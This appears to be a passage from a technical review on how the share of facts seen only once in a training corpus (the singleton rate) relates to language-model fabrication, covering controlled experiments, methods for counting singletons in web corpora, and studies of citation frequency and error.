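Researchers can build small corpora with a chosen singleton rate, train models on them and count the false statements, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model because they can't alter its corpus. If fabrication changes when only the frequencies of the facts change, the frequencies must be the cause. Miao and Kearns ran the first systematic tests of this kind, published in 2025 and extended in 2026. Kalai and colleagues cite this work as evidence on how fabrication, the singleton rate and calibration are related.

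### Film records

The simplest test uses film records from IMDb. Each record lists an actor, a costar, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and any combination outside the full list of records counts as false. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it. For example, the chance that a model picks a genre after a director's name is proportional to how often that genre followed that name in training.

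A bigram model fabricates by joining parts of different records. If two films have the same director, the model can copy the first film's record up to the director's name and then continue with the second film's genre and year. Every pair of neighbouring entries in the resulting record comes from the training set, but the record as a whole is false.

To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns gave each record a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most records get few copies and some get many. They drew the training set at random from all the copies, so the draws were independent, as the theory assumes. In the 2025 version, they made 5,000 draws from 20,000 films. When the films had nearly equal numbers of copies, the singleton rate was about 80%, close to the 78% expected on average for equally common films. When a few films had most of the copies, the rate fell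 to almost zero.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 80%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0 to 45%, roughly in a straight line. In the 2026 version, which used 10,000 film records, fabrication rose from about 0 to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%.

The pattern was much weaker when the numbers of copies followed a normal or Poisson distribution. These distributions make most films about equally common, so the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90% whatever the settings. With a slope of one half, fabrication would rise by only 10 percentage points over that range, which random variation could easily hide.

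### Why the slope can be one half

A slope of one half does not contradict Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate and the bigram models were not well calibrated. At a singleton rate of 80% and a fabrication rate of 45%, the theorem implies a miscalibration of at least 35 percentage points, ignoring its small error terms.

If the unseen mass is also about 80%, this miscalibration comes from the model repeating training records too often. The source would give those records only 20% of its probability. The model fabricates 45% of the time and nearly all of its other output repeats training records, so it produces them about 55% of the time.

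Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. If it rises exactly half as fast, the bound, which is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, has a slope of one half. If miscalibration rises faster, the bound has a smaller slope and the measured fabrication rate lies above it. Either way, the data are consistent with the theorem.

Miao and Kearns remark on the slope of about 0.5, but they did not fit coefficients for the singleton rate and miscalibration. Such coefficients would have been hard to interpret because the two quantities rise together, so a regression can't reliably separate their effects on fabrication. The theorem also gives only a minimum fabrication rate, and a model can satisfy it at any higher rate. The slope of 0.5 describes these bigram models and this way of generating data, and we have no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

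### Neural networks and invented facts

Bigram models are far simpler than modern language models, so Miao and Kearns also tested neural networks. In the 2025 version, they put over 1,000 invented statements into a prompt for Google's Gemini. Each statement used the same sentence about a secret message found in a cave, filled in with six made-up items such as a ten-digit number, a fictional name and a long random string. Over 100 rounds, Gemini fabricated more as the prompt's singleton rate rose from 10% to 90%.

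Nobody could guess a random string of 16 bytes, so any statement that Gemini did not copy exactly was certain to be false. The result therefore shows that Gemini copied less reliably, or invented more, when the statements in its prompt rarely repeated. The theorem concerns a model's training data, but this test used text in a prompt.

The 2026 version comes closer to the theorem. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two families of language models from 2019, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Each biography gives a person's name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. Because the people don't exist, neither model could have learned about them in pretraining. Fabrication again rose with the singleton rate.

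Researchers have also used invented biographies to study a model's confidence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) on the biographies of 64,000 invented people, then compared its predictions for them with its predictions for 16,000 people it had never seen. The model was overconfident about the unseen people, but less confident than it was about the people in its training data. The confidence of such a model therefore gives some indication of which answers are fabricated, though the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

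### Repeating some of the training examples

Making a model miscalibrated on purpose lowers the theorem's guaranteed minimum for fabrication, so it may reduce fabrication without the developer having to collect more facts. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating some of the training examples.

For example, suppose a bigram model is trained on a source that mentions films A and B equally often, and the films share a director and nothing else. The model starts with one of the films, then generates the director, then one of the two endings.

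| Copies of A and B in training | Fabrication rate | Output that is record A | Output that is record B | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 and 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 10 and 1 | 17% | 83% | 1% | 49% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Repeating record A ten times cuts fabrication by two thirds, mainly because the model now writes about A most of the time. It now almost never gets B right. Repeating both records equally changes nothing, because a bigram model depends only on proportions.

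The film experiments showed the same pattern. Miao and Kearns added one extra copy of some of the 5,000 training records, starting with 312. Miscalibration jumped immediately, and fabrication fell as they duplicated more records, by up to 50% when the singleton rate was high. Once they had duplicated every record, both measures returned to their starting values.

In T5-Small, the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times cut fabrication by about 40% at a singleton rate of 27.65%. In the GPT-2 models, the effect depended on timing, and repetition late in training increased fabrication. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum fabrication rate but a model can stay above it, and some kinds of miscalibration make a model fabricate more.

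Miao and Kearns argue from these results that developers should reconsider removing nearly all duplicates from their corpora. The T5 result supports testing the idea, but the reversal in GPT-2 means developers can't assume repetition will help. The toy case also suggests that favouring the repeated facts may make a model less reliable on the others, which overall fabrication rates don't show.

Repetition also complicates the forecast. Suppose the examples repeated for T5-Small were a random 5% of the training set. Counting every copy as a mention would lower the singleton rate from 27.65% to about 18%, yet the training set would be missing exactly the same people. The copies are not new draws from the source, so only the original rate estimates the unseen mass.

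### Models that memorise

Das and Srivastava reran the experiment on the invented biographies with models that use the previous one to four entries as context. Each model's innovation rate, the share of its output that was not in the training set, exactly equaled its fabrication rate. This means none of the new records was true, which is unsurprising because the facts were arbitrary.

Models that used three or more previous entries as context rarely generated a new record, so they fabricated very little even though they were trained on the same kind of corpus as the bigram models. Few biographies share three entries in a row, so these models could rarely switch from one person to another. Miao and Kearns also found that models with longer contexts generally fabricated less, although the relationships between fabrication, the singleton rate and miscalibration stayed the same.

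A long-context model of this kind does little more than repeat its corpus. If much of the source is missing from the training set, the model is consistent with the theorem because it is badly miscalibrated. The singleton rate was therefore not enough to predict the fabrication rate without knowing the type of model.

Das and Srivastava's other experiment used customer reviews, where some new outputs might have been acceptable. The human judges' rejection rate still closely followed the innovation rate, but this is partly a result of the method. The judges labelled about 900 generated texts, none of which was in the training data, so the comparison mainly shows that they rejected most new texts.

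Das and Srivastava also checked whether slight rewordings inflated the innovation rate. They counted a text as new only if it scored below 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning when compared with every review in the training data. This stricter rate also followed the judges' ratings. The measure could be useful for large corpora, where models can't be expected to repeat known facts word for word, but results from models that predict each word from the last few are weak evidence of how well it would work there.

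### When a model can guess what is missing

In the experiments so far, a new statement was almost certain to be false. That isn't true in science, where a chemist may have good reason to expect that an unrecorded compound exists. Uzunoglu and colleagues adapt the theory to such cases. They define a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data, so a model has to generate unseen statements to produce either discoveries or fabrications.

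Kalai and Vempala's theorem allows almost no discoveries, because its assumptions give every unseen statement the same tiny probability of being true. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead divide unseen statements into two groups. The first, called the frontier, contains statements that the training data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. The second contains all other unseen statements, which are still treated as equally unlikely to be true.

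Let θ be the average probability that a frontier statement is true, where each statement counts in proportion to how often the model generates it. Then

expected discoveries / expected fabrications on the frontier = θ / (1 − θ).

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the exchange rate between discovery and hallucination. On average, the model makes one false guess on the frontier for each discovery if θ is 50%, and nine if θ is 10%. This follows because, on average, a fraction θ of the model's frontier output is true and the rest is false.

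The singleton rate limits how much a model can discover. Suppose every frontier statement has a probability between ℓ and h of being true, and a fraction c of the model's unseen output is on the frontier. When sampling errors are negligible, the expected discovery rate is

at most h × (singleton rate + miscalibration), and

at least ℓ × c × (singleton rate − miscalibration).

These bounds also need a condition on how calibration groups statements, namely that no group mixes frontier statements with ones from the training data.

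Suppose a calibrated model is used in a domain with a singleton rate of 15%, so about 15% of what it generates will be unseen statements. If 80% of these are on the frontier and θ is 25%, frontier statements make up 12% of the output, with 3 points being discoveries and 9 points fabrications. The other 3 points are unseen statements off the frontier, which are nearly all false, so the fabrication rate is 12% instead of 15%. If ℓ is 10% and h is 50%, the bounds guarantee only that the discovery rate is between 1.2% and 7.5%.

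In a domain with this kind of structure, the singleton rate is no longer a lower bound on the fabrication rate. It still estimates how often a calibrated model makes statements that go beyond its corpus, but how many of those statements are false depends on how well the model can guess. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on a frontier statement's probability are hard to estimate in practice, so the singleton rate alone doesn't give the fabrication rate of a scientific domain.

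### Materials and DNA sequences

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks. In the first, the model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's geometry, and must propose the material's formula. The training examples come from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test uses formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

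In the second task, the model is given a 200-base DNA sequence that regulates genes, along with the desired changes in its activity in three human cell lines, and has to find the single edit that produces them. The measurements date from October 2024, also after both cutoffs, so Uzunoglu and colleagues held out random examples for the test.

The experiments used training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. For materials, a singleton is a set of elements that appears only once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, both belong to the hydrogen–oxygen set. For DNA, a singleton is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other. Each model first learned to give direct answers, from 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for DNA. It then trained on 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. Within each domain,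 the training sets for a given stage were all the same size, and each model went through its set once.

Higher singleton rates led to more discoveries in both domains, for both models and after both stages of training. In the materials task, gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of test examples at a singleton rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Most of the gain came between 50% and 100%, so even here the effect wasn't proportional to the singleton rate. Leaving out the crystal's geometry lowered all three scores, but the gain from 0% to 100% stayed about the same, at 6.7 points. Letting the model reason for longer raised its scores but didn't remove the trend.

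In the film experiments, Miao and Kearns drew their training sets at random from sources with different frequencies, so more singletons meant that more of the source was missing. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead selected examples from a single database to reach each target rate. Their sets aren't random samples, so a singleton rate of zero doesn't estimate how much of the database a set leaves out. Their experiments show that the frequencies in the training data affect discovery, but they test the Good–Turing part of the theory less directly.

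### Diversity and repeated training

Discoveries increased with the singleton rate even when the number of different combinations in the training set was fixed. Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements, while the singleton rate ranged from 0% to 40%. The result rules out the simpler explanation that sets with more singletons help because they contain more combinations.

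Even with this control, the benefit might come from the singletons, from the heavier repetition of the other combinations, or from having both. Adding singletons while keeping the size and diversity of the set fixed requires repeating other combinations more. At a singleton rate of 0%, each combination appears twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appear once, and the other 6,000 examples cover 1,000 combinations, which appear six times each.

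Another experiment trained gpt-oss-20b on the same second-stage training sets for three or five passes instead of one. Repeating the whole training set has no effect on a bigram model because the proportions stay the same, but a neural network can become more confident with each pass. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was about the same at every singleton rate after one pass, but after three or five passes it was larger at higher singleton rates.

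The discovery rate then became roughly flat across singleton rates, because extra passes helped when the singleton rate was low but a single pass was best when it was high. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum for discoveries just as it does for fabrications. A singleton rate counted before training may therefore no longer be a useful forecast if developers train on the same data many times.

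### No fixed conversion

Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the effect of singletons on fabrication depended on what they asked gpt-oss-20b. On held-out materials from the same database copy as the training data, higher singleton rates led the model to propose more formulas it had not seen in training, and both discoveries and fabrications increased, as the exchange rate implies. On the training examples, every correct answer was already in the data, so all the additional unseen formulas were fabrications.

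For materials added to the database later, the effect reversed, and the model fabricated less at higher singleton rates. At every rate, 98–99% of the model's output was unseen, so this share had almost no room to grow, and higher rates instead shifted output from fabrications to discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change in the source. The Good–Turing estimate applies only to new draws from the same source, and 72.3% of the later materials contained combinations of elements absent from the training data.

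The fabrication rates in these tests are probably too high. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded formula exactly, although another material might also have met the requirements. This scoring rule affects the size of the rates more than whether they rise or fall with the singleton rate, since it was applied at every singleton rate.

Raising the singleton rate by 10 points added about 5 points of fabrication in bigram models, but it can add almost nothing in models that memorise whole records, and on the later materials it reduced fabrication. The evidence that fact frequencies cause these changes is good, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves. But it comes from small or fine-tuned models trained on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, some of them invented, about a single subject, whereas a base model learns from trillions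 of tokens about many subjects. Before using a singleton rate to forecast a base model's fabrication rate, one would have to measure how the two rates are related in similar models, using questions from the same source as the corpus.

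## Counting singletons in a real corpus

Researchers who build a corpus from film records or invented biographies know every fact in it. A web corpus comes with no list of facts, so before counting singletons we have to find the facts, decide which sentences state the same fact, and decide which pages are copies. These decisions can change the singleton rate by more than its statistical margin of error.

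For birth dates, the procedure has six steps:

1. Define the domain, such as people's birth dates, before counting anything.
2. Turn each mention into a triple of entity, relation and value, such as (Ana Silva, date of birth, 3 March 1950).
3. Merge triples that state the same fact in different words.
4. Group copies, so that a page and its reprints count as one mention.
5. Count the people who have exactly one mention.
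6. Divide by the number of mentions and add the margin of error for that many mentions.

The running example has 10,000 mentions and 1,500 singletons, so the correct rate is 15%. This table shows how much a single mistake would change it.

| Mistake | Singleton rate |
|---|---|
| Missing 20% of mentions at random | 17.4% |
| Misreading 2% of mentions as new facts | 16.9% |
| Failing to merge the two mentions of half the people who appear twice | 20% |
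| Merging 100 pairs of namesakes who each appear once | 13% |
| Discarding everyone who appears once as probable noise | 0% |

### Choosing the domain before counting

The last mistake in the table is a badly chosen domain. Someone who suspects that names appearing only once are typing errors might exclude them from the domain. The singleton rate then falls to zero, but the corpus still lacks the same birthdays.

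Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, prove that Good–Turing works for any domain within a source that we choose in advance, with an average squared error on the order of 1/n. They also show that it can fail if we choose the domain using the same data. Choosing after looking at the counts is still safe if we choose from a simple family of domains, such as people born after a certain year, with the year picked later. The error bound grows with the VC dimension of the family, which is only 1 for cutoffs of this kind.

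Feldman and colleagues mainly apply their estimate to a predictor that follows a general rule and memorises the exceptions. Its error rate is the unseen mass of the exceptions, so we should count only the singletons that the rule gets wrong. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 mentions of people's nationalities and 1,000 singletons, and the rule "people are citizens of the country where they were born" is right for 800 of those singletons. Only the other 200 count, so the forecast is 2% instead of 10%. Feldman and colleagues guarantee this estimate if the rule comes from a simple enough family or depends little on the particular corpus. Either condition would be hard to check for a large neural network. This problem doesn't arise for birth dates, because no rule predicts them.

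### Extracting and merging facts

If the count misses mentions at random, the corpus looks smaller than the one the model learned from. Some people with one mention disappear from the count, but others drop from two mentions to one, and the total number of mentions falls. The estimate of the unseen-fact mass is then too high.

Misses that aren't random can have the opposite effect. If a program keeps only names it can link to an encyclopedia, it will drop many people who appear in a single obituary, and the estimate will be too low. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* that linking names to a catalogue can also introduce extraction errors, and they count strings of text instead.

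A misread date almost always looks like a new fact, so it is counted as a singleton. In the running example, misreading 2% of mentions raises the estimate by about two percentage points. The same error rate distorts the estimate far more in a well-covered domain. A corpus with 10,000 mentions of capitals and two singletons has a singleton rate of 0.02%, and misreading 2% of mentions could raise it to about 2%, roughly 100 times the correct rate.

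Counting by question avoids much of this. Kalai and colleagues define singletons this way in their theorem about questions and answers. The item is then "Ana Silva's date of birth", whatever date each page gives. A misread date adds to that item's count instead of creating a new item, though a misread name still creates a new one.

Unmerged paraphrases also push the estimate up. If one page says "Ana Silva was born on 3 March 1950" and another has "Silva, A. (b. 3/3/50)", failing to match them turns one person with two mentions into two singletons. If we merged nothing and every page used its own wording, the singleton rate would be 100%. Merging too much lowers the estimate, because two people called John Smith who each appear once become one person with two mentions.

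We can correct for some of these mistakes by checking a sample. Suppose we draw 100 of the 1,500 apparent singletons, search for each person by hand, and find another mention for 20 of them. The corrected singleton rate is 12%, with a 95% range of about 10.8% to 13.2% because we checked only 100 people. We should also check people with two mentions, because a false merge can make two singletons look like one person mentioned twice. The Good–Turing margin allows only for chance in sampling the corpus, so it doesn't cover any of these errors.

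### Searching trillion-token corpora

Checking for other mentions by hand requires a fast way to search the corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) provides one for four open corpora, including Dolma, that total 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where "Ana Silva was born" starts are next to each other in this list, so the tool can count them by finding only the first and the last. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the string is.

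The index takes up 3.5 times as much disk space as the tokenised corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index 44% of the size of the corpus, which makes it possible to search petabytes of text.

An exact search misses other date formats, nicknames, and sentences such as "She was born two years after her brother". Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-4o list paraphrases of the key phrases in each question and searching for each one with different capitalization and spacing. Infini-gram can also find pages that contain several strings at once, such as "Ana Silva" and either "3 March 1950" or "March 3, 1950". This finds more mentions, but it also matches pages where the date belongs to someone else, such as a list of people.

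Some newer tools allow for variation in wording. *SoftMatcha* (2025) compares words by their vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, so a search for "Theorem 1" can also find "Lemma 5". *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for added or missing words. Yoneda and colleagues used it to find test questions that exact searches had missed in training corpora.

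Soft matching is too loose to decide whether two sentences state the same arbitrary fact, because similar phrases can refer to different things, such as "Theorem 1" and "Lemma 5". Yoneda and colleagues' measure gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. A search for a birthday in March would probably also return birthdays in May. Soft search can find candidates, but a person or a stricter program has to check them.

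These tools can't list every fact in a corpus, because we have to know what to search for, but we can estimate the singleton rate without a full list. We can extract 400 birth-date mentions from randomly chosen pages and search the whole corpus for another mention of the same fact. The share with no other mention estimates the singleton rate, with a margin of about 3.5 percentage points if the rate is 15%. This margin is in addition to the usual Good–Turing margin. With 400 cases, a person can judge each possible match, which is probably more reliable than running an automatic extractor over trillions of tokens.

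### Counting by similarity

Another approach is to measure the distance between statements instead of deciding which ones state the same fact. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends Good–Turing to this case. For a chosen distance r, the share of mentions that have no other mention within r estimates the probability that the next mention will be farther than r from everything in the corpus.

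The bias is still at most 1/n. With 10,000 mentions, Maurer's 95% margin is 7.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for exact matches.

Similar statements don't fall into distinct groups. "Jon Smith" is one letter away from "John Smith", which is one letter away from "John Smyth", but "Jon Smith" and "John Smyth" are two letters apart. If r is one letter, we can't say whether these are one name, two or three. Maurer's estimate doesn't require us to decide, because it depends only on whether each mention has a neighbour.

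Overlap can make the unseen mass unpredictable. In one of Maurer's examples, nearly all the points are far apart, but one rare point is close to all of them. If the sample includes that point, the unseen mass drops from nearly 100% to zero. The estimate also drops, so it stays accurate for the sample we have, even though no one can reliably estimate the average over all possible samples.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the squared error remains on the order of 1/n for any definition of similarity, even if A can resemble B without B resembling A. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the related probability that the next mention will resemble a fact seen exactly k times, where k is at least 1. Yi proves that for k up to n/2, the worst-case squared error is on the order of √k/n, the same as for exact matches. This removes an extra log n from the earlier bound by Feldman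 and colleagues, who had asked whether it was necessary. With 10,000 mentions and k = 1, Yi's bound limits the typical error to 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.4 under the earlier bound.

These guarantees apply to whatever definition of similarity we fix in advance, but they don't ensure that similar statements give the same fact. "Ana was born on 3 March" and "Eva was born on 3 March" differ by one word but state different facts, while two paraphrases of one fact may have few words in common. A large r therefore merges statements about different people and makes the estimate too low, while a small r leaves paraphrases unmerged and makes it too high. Similarity works better when an approximate answer is good enough, such as a town's population to the nearest thousand.

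### Copies

If we duplicate every page in a corpus, the singleton rate falls to zero, although the corpus contains the same facts. Good–Turing assumes that each mention is an independent draw from the source, and a copy isn't one. Deleting repeats can make the rate too high. These are the results of four ways of counting the running example.

| What we count | Mentions | Singletons | Singleton rate |
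|---|---|---|---|
| Each independent mention once | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |
| All mentions, if 30% have one copy each | 13,000 | 1,050 | 8.1% |
| All mentions, if every one has a copy | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Each fact once | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

We want to remove copies but keep independent repeats. A news agency's obituary that appears in 50 newspapers counts as one mention. If two reporters each look up Ana's birthday and write it down, that counts as two mentions, even if their sentences are identical. A program that deletes whole duplicate pages will keep both reporters' articles, but one that deletes repeated sentences may remove one of the two sentences and turn Ana's birthday into a singleton.

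Counting singletons before deduplication tends to underestimate the unseen-fact mass, and counting them after aggressive deduplication tends to overestimate it. If the other steps are sound, the right figure probably lies between the two estimates. When both counts give a similar rate, copying isn't a serious problem in that domain.

Copies also come from repeated archiving. Zhang and colleagues searched RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens that includes Common Crawl pages from five different years. The string "21, 1848", part of the Communist Manifesto's publication date, appears between 705 and 1,009 times in each year's pages. They add the yearly counts, which is reasonable for measuring how often a model was trained on the text. Doing so would be a mistake in a singleton count, because a page that stayed online throughout could contribute five mentions of the same birthday.

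As in Miao and Kearns's repetition experiments, copies don't change which birthdays are missing from the corpus, so we should estimate the unseen mass from independent mentions, even if the model trained on all the copies. We should also use the number of independent mentions to calculate the margin of error, because counting copies would make it too narrow.

### Mentions that depend on one another

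Copies are an extreme case of dependence. A page about one person may give that person's birthday in the first sentence, in a table and at the end. Suppose each mention in a sequence has a three-quarters chance of repeating the previous fact, and otherwise gives the birthday of someone drawn uniformly at random from a million people. In 10,000 mentions, we expect about 2,500 different people, of whom about 625 appear only once. The singleton rate is about 6%, but more than 99% of the million people are missing from the corpus.

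Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse sequences like this, in which each item depends on the one before. They prove that the Good–Turing estimate can stay far too low however long the sequence is, if the source covers enough people. For each mention, their own method ignores everything within a window on either side and checks whether the fact appears in the rest of the sequence. The new estimate is the share of mentions whose fact does not appear there. In the example above, a wide enough window would correctly give nearly 100%.

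The squared error of this estimate is roughly T/n, where T is about the number of steps before the sequence no longer depends on where it started. If T is 100, an estimate from 10,000 mentions is only about as accurate as one from 100 independent mentions. Making the window too wide adds little error. In simulations with independent draws, wider windows were only slightly less accurate than plain Good–Turing.

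Pananjady and colleagues also tested their method on the words of *A Tale of Two Cities*. As the passages grew from 600 to 19,200 words, the unseen mass fell from about 45% to about 10%, and the windowed estimate stayed close to it. Plain Good–Turing was about as accurate, so dependence between neighbouring words caused few problems in this novel. Facts probably repeat in tighter clusters than words do, because a page tends to stay on one subject.

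On the web, the natural window is a page or a website. Counting each fact once per page removes repeats within the page. We can handle copies similarly by ignoring a mention's own copies when we check whether its fact appears elsewhere. In the table's example with 30% copies, 1,950 of the 13,000 mentions state a fact that appears only in that mention and its copies. This gives the correct rate of 15% without deleting any copies.

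A test on real text gives some idea of how much dependence remains after ordinary counting. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a kind of overfitting that occurs when models train repeatedly on the same text. To explain it, they measured how often a sequence of two or three tokens continues with a token that never followed it in the training text. They took counts from about 50 million training tokens and checked them against a separate sample of about 49 million.

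They estimated this rate separately for sequences of different frequencies. To predict what follows a sequence that appears F times in training, they calculated the share of continuations that occur only once among all sequences that appear F + 1 times. This is the usual Good–Turing method of removing one observation and treating it as the next one.

The estimates tracked the effect of frequency closely but were consistently too low. For two-token sequences that appeared once in training, the estimated rate was 69.9% and the measured rate was 79.0%. For three-token sequences, the figures were 66.9% and 78.0%. Across all frequencies from 1 to 1,000, the estimate was between 86% and 94% of the measured rate.

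Differences between the two text samples could explain part of the gap, but Yu and colleagues found a similar gap when they split the training sample in half. They also point out that natural text violates the independence assumption. Repeated phrases within a document would produce an error in this direction, although their test doesn't isolate the cause. If fact counts had the same bias, an estimate of 15% would correspond to a true unseen mass of 16% to 17.5%. Token sequences aren't facts, so we shouldn't use these figures as a correction, but they are a reason to expect even careful counts to be somewhat low.

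### What the corpus mentions and what users ask

A developer wants to know how often the birthdays users ask about will be missing from the corpus. Even a perfect singleton count only estimates this rate for birthdays mentioned in new text from the corpus's source.

In principle, we can correct for the difference by weighting the singletons. Let u(y) be the share of users' questions that concern fact y, and p(y) the source's probability of mentioning it. Then

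unseen mass for users ≈ (1/n) × Σ u(y)/p(y),

where the sum covers the singletons. If users ask about a person twice as often as the source mentions them, that person counts as two singletons. The formula works for the same reason as Good–Turing, since a fact appears exactly once with probability close to np(y) times its chance of being absent. The p(y) cancels and leaves u(y).

We rarely know p(y) for an individual singleton, so we have to work with groups. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 mentions concern politicians, athletes and entertainers, and 300 of these are singletons. The other 4,000 concern everyone else, and 1,200 of these are singletons. The singleton rates are then 5% and 30%.

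| Share of users' questions about the first group | Unseen mass for users |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 60%, as in the corpus | 15% |
| 20% | 25% |

We have to define the groups by something other than corpus frequency, such as occupation, for the same reason that we fix the domain in advance. The correction also assumes that, within each group, users ask about people in proportion to how often the source mentions them. If users ask mostly about the best-known athletes, 5% is too high for that group.

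No weighting can account for people the source never mentions. For example, a user may ask for a neighbour's birthday that no website gives. That birthday adds nothing to the source's unseen mass, so if such questions are common, the estimate will be too low however carefully we count.

### Looking the answers up

If we have a sample of real questions, we can directly measure what share of their answers is missing from the corpus. For birth dates, we would draw 400 questions at random from users' conversations, find the correct answers in reliable records, and search the corpus for each one. The share we can't find estimates the unseen mass for the questions users ask. The 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 percentage points, and it is about 3.5 points if 15% of the answers are missing.

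This test avoids most of the problems with singleton counts. Copies don't matter, because the test only checks whether an answer is in the corpus. The corpus doesn't have to be made of independent draws, since the margin depends only on how we chose the questions. The questions, including those about people the source never mentions, already have the right weights.

If we overlook a differently worded answer, the estimate will be too high, and if we mistake a namesake's birthday for the right one, it will be too low.

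Finding the correct answers is harder. Answers that a checker can find online are also more likely to be in the corpus, so leaving out the questions the checker can't answer makes the estimate too low. Suppose a checker finds 360 of the 400 answers, and 36 of those are missing from the corpus. That is 10% of the questions we could check, but the figure for all 400 could be from 9% to 19%, depending on how many of the other 40 answers are also missing. We should report that range along with the sampling margin.

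Direct testing is better when we have real questions and can search the corpus, especially if users' interests differ from what the corpus covers. It also works well when almost nothing is missing. If we find all 400 answers in the corpus, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.75% are missing, while with two singletons in 10,000 mentions, we can guarantee only that the unseen mass is below about 5%.

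Singleton counts are better than direct tests when no questions exist yet, as when a developer is choosing a corpus for a model that nobody has used. They also take less work when there are many domains. Direct tests of fifty domains would require 20,000 answers, while one extraction program could count the singletons in all fifty. Singleton counts can also be more precise. With 10,000 independent mentions, a singleton rate of 15% is typically within half a percentage point of the unseen mass, while a direct test would need about 4,900 questions for a margin of one percentage point.

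When both methods are possible, a small direct test is a good check on the count. If the singleton rate is 5% but the corpus lacks the answers to 20% of users' questions, the count could be off because of undetected copies, or users may be asking about people the corpus rarely mentions. Weighting the questions to match the corpus would help distinguish the two, because it should close the gap only if the difference comes from what users ask.

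## Do corpus counts predict the errors of large models?

Two studies from 2023 link a model's accuracy to how common an entity is. Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer questions more accurately when more of their training documents mention the relevant entity, such as the person in the question. Mallen and colleagues found that a model's memory is reliable only for popular entities. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by others that found the same pattern across a range of models. More recent tests cover newer models and several fields of knowledge, and in some, researchers look facts up in the training corpus. Most still measure frequency indirectly, for instance through citations, so they test the idea behind the singleton rate more than the rate itself.

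### Authors of rarely cited papers

We can't infer who wrote a paper from its title, so authorship is an arbitrary fact. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga et al., 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The study covered eight fields and drew up to 100 papers per field from each of 13 citation ranges, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096.

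The training corpora of these models are private, so Zhong and colleagues used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in them. To check this, they searched two open corpora for about 6,000 paper titles, each together with the first author's name. The average number of matches was near zero for papers with up to four citations and generally rose with more citations.

The error rate is the number of false names in an answer plus the number of true names it omits, divided by the number of different names in the answer and the true author list combined. If Silva and Costa wrote a paper and the model answers "Silva and Reis", the error rate is 2/3. For papers with 0–2 citations, all three models had error rates above 98%. For the most cited papers, the rate was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds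 of an error by about 35%, after controlling for its field, year, title length and number of authors. At that pace, ten doublings would reduce an error rate of 98% to about 40%.

Error fell as citations rose in all 24 combinations of field and model, and counting only the false names gave the same trend. But the level of error depends heavily on the test's design. The prompt required a list of names and offered no way to abstain, so a model that didn't know the authors could only guess. The sample also contains far more highly cited papers than a random one would. Of the 1.92 million papers in the full collection, 37% had at most two citations and only 178 had more than 4,096.

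### Differences between topics and fields

A forecast by domain has to predict differences between subjects, not just between famous and obscure papers. Smith and colleagues come closest to testing this. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked the references against online databases, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. They measured a topic's frequency by the number of works about it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change and 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas.

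For 16 models from four families, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

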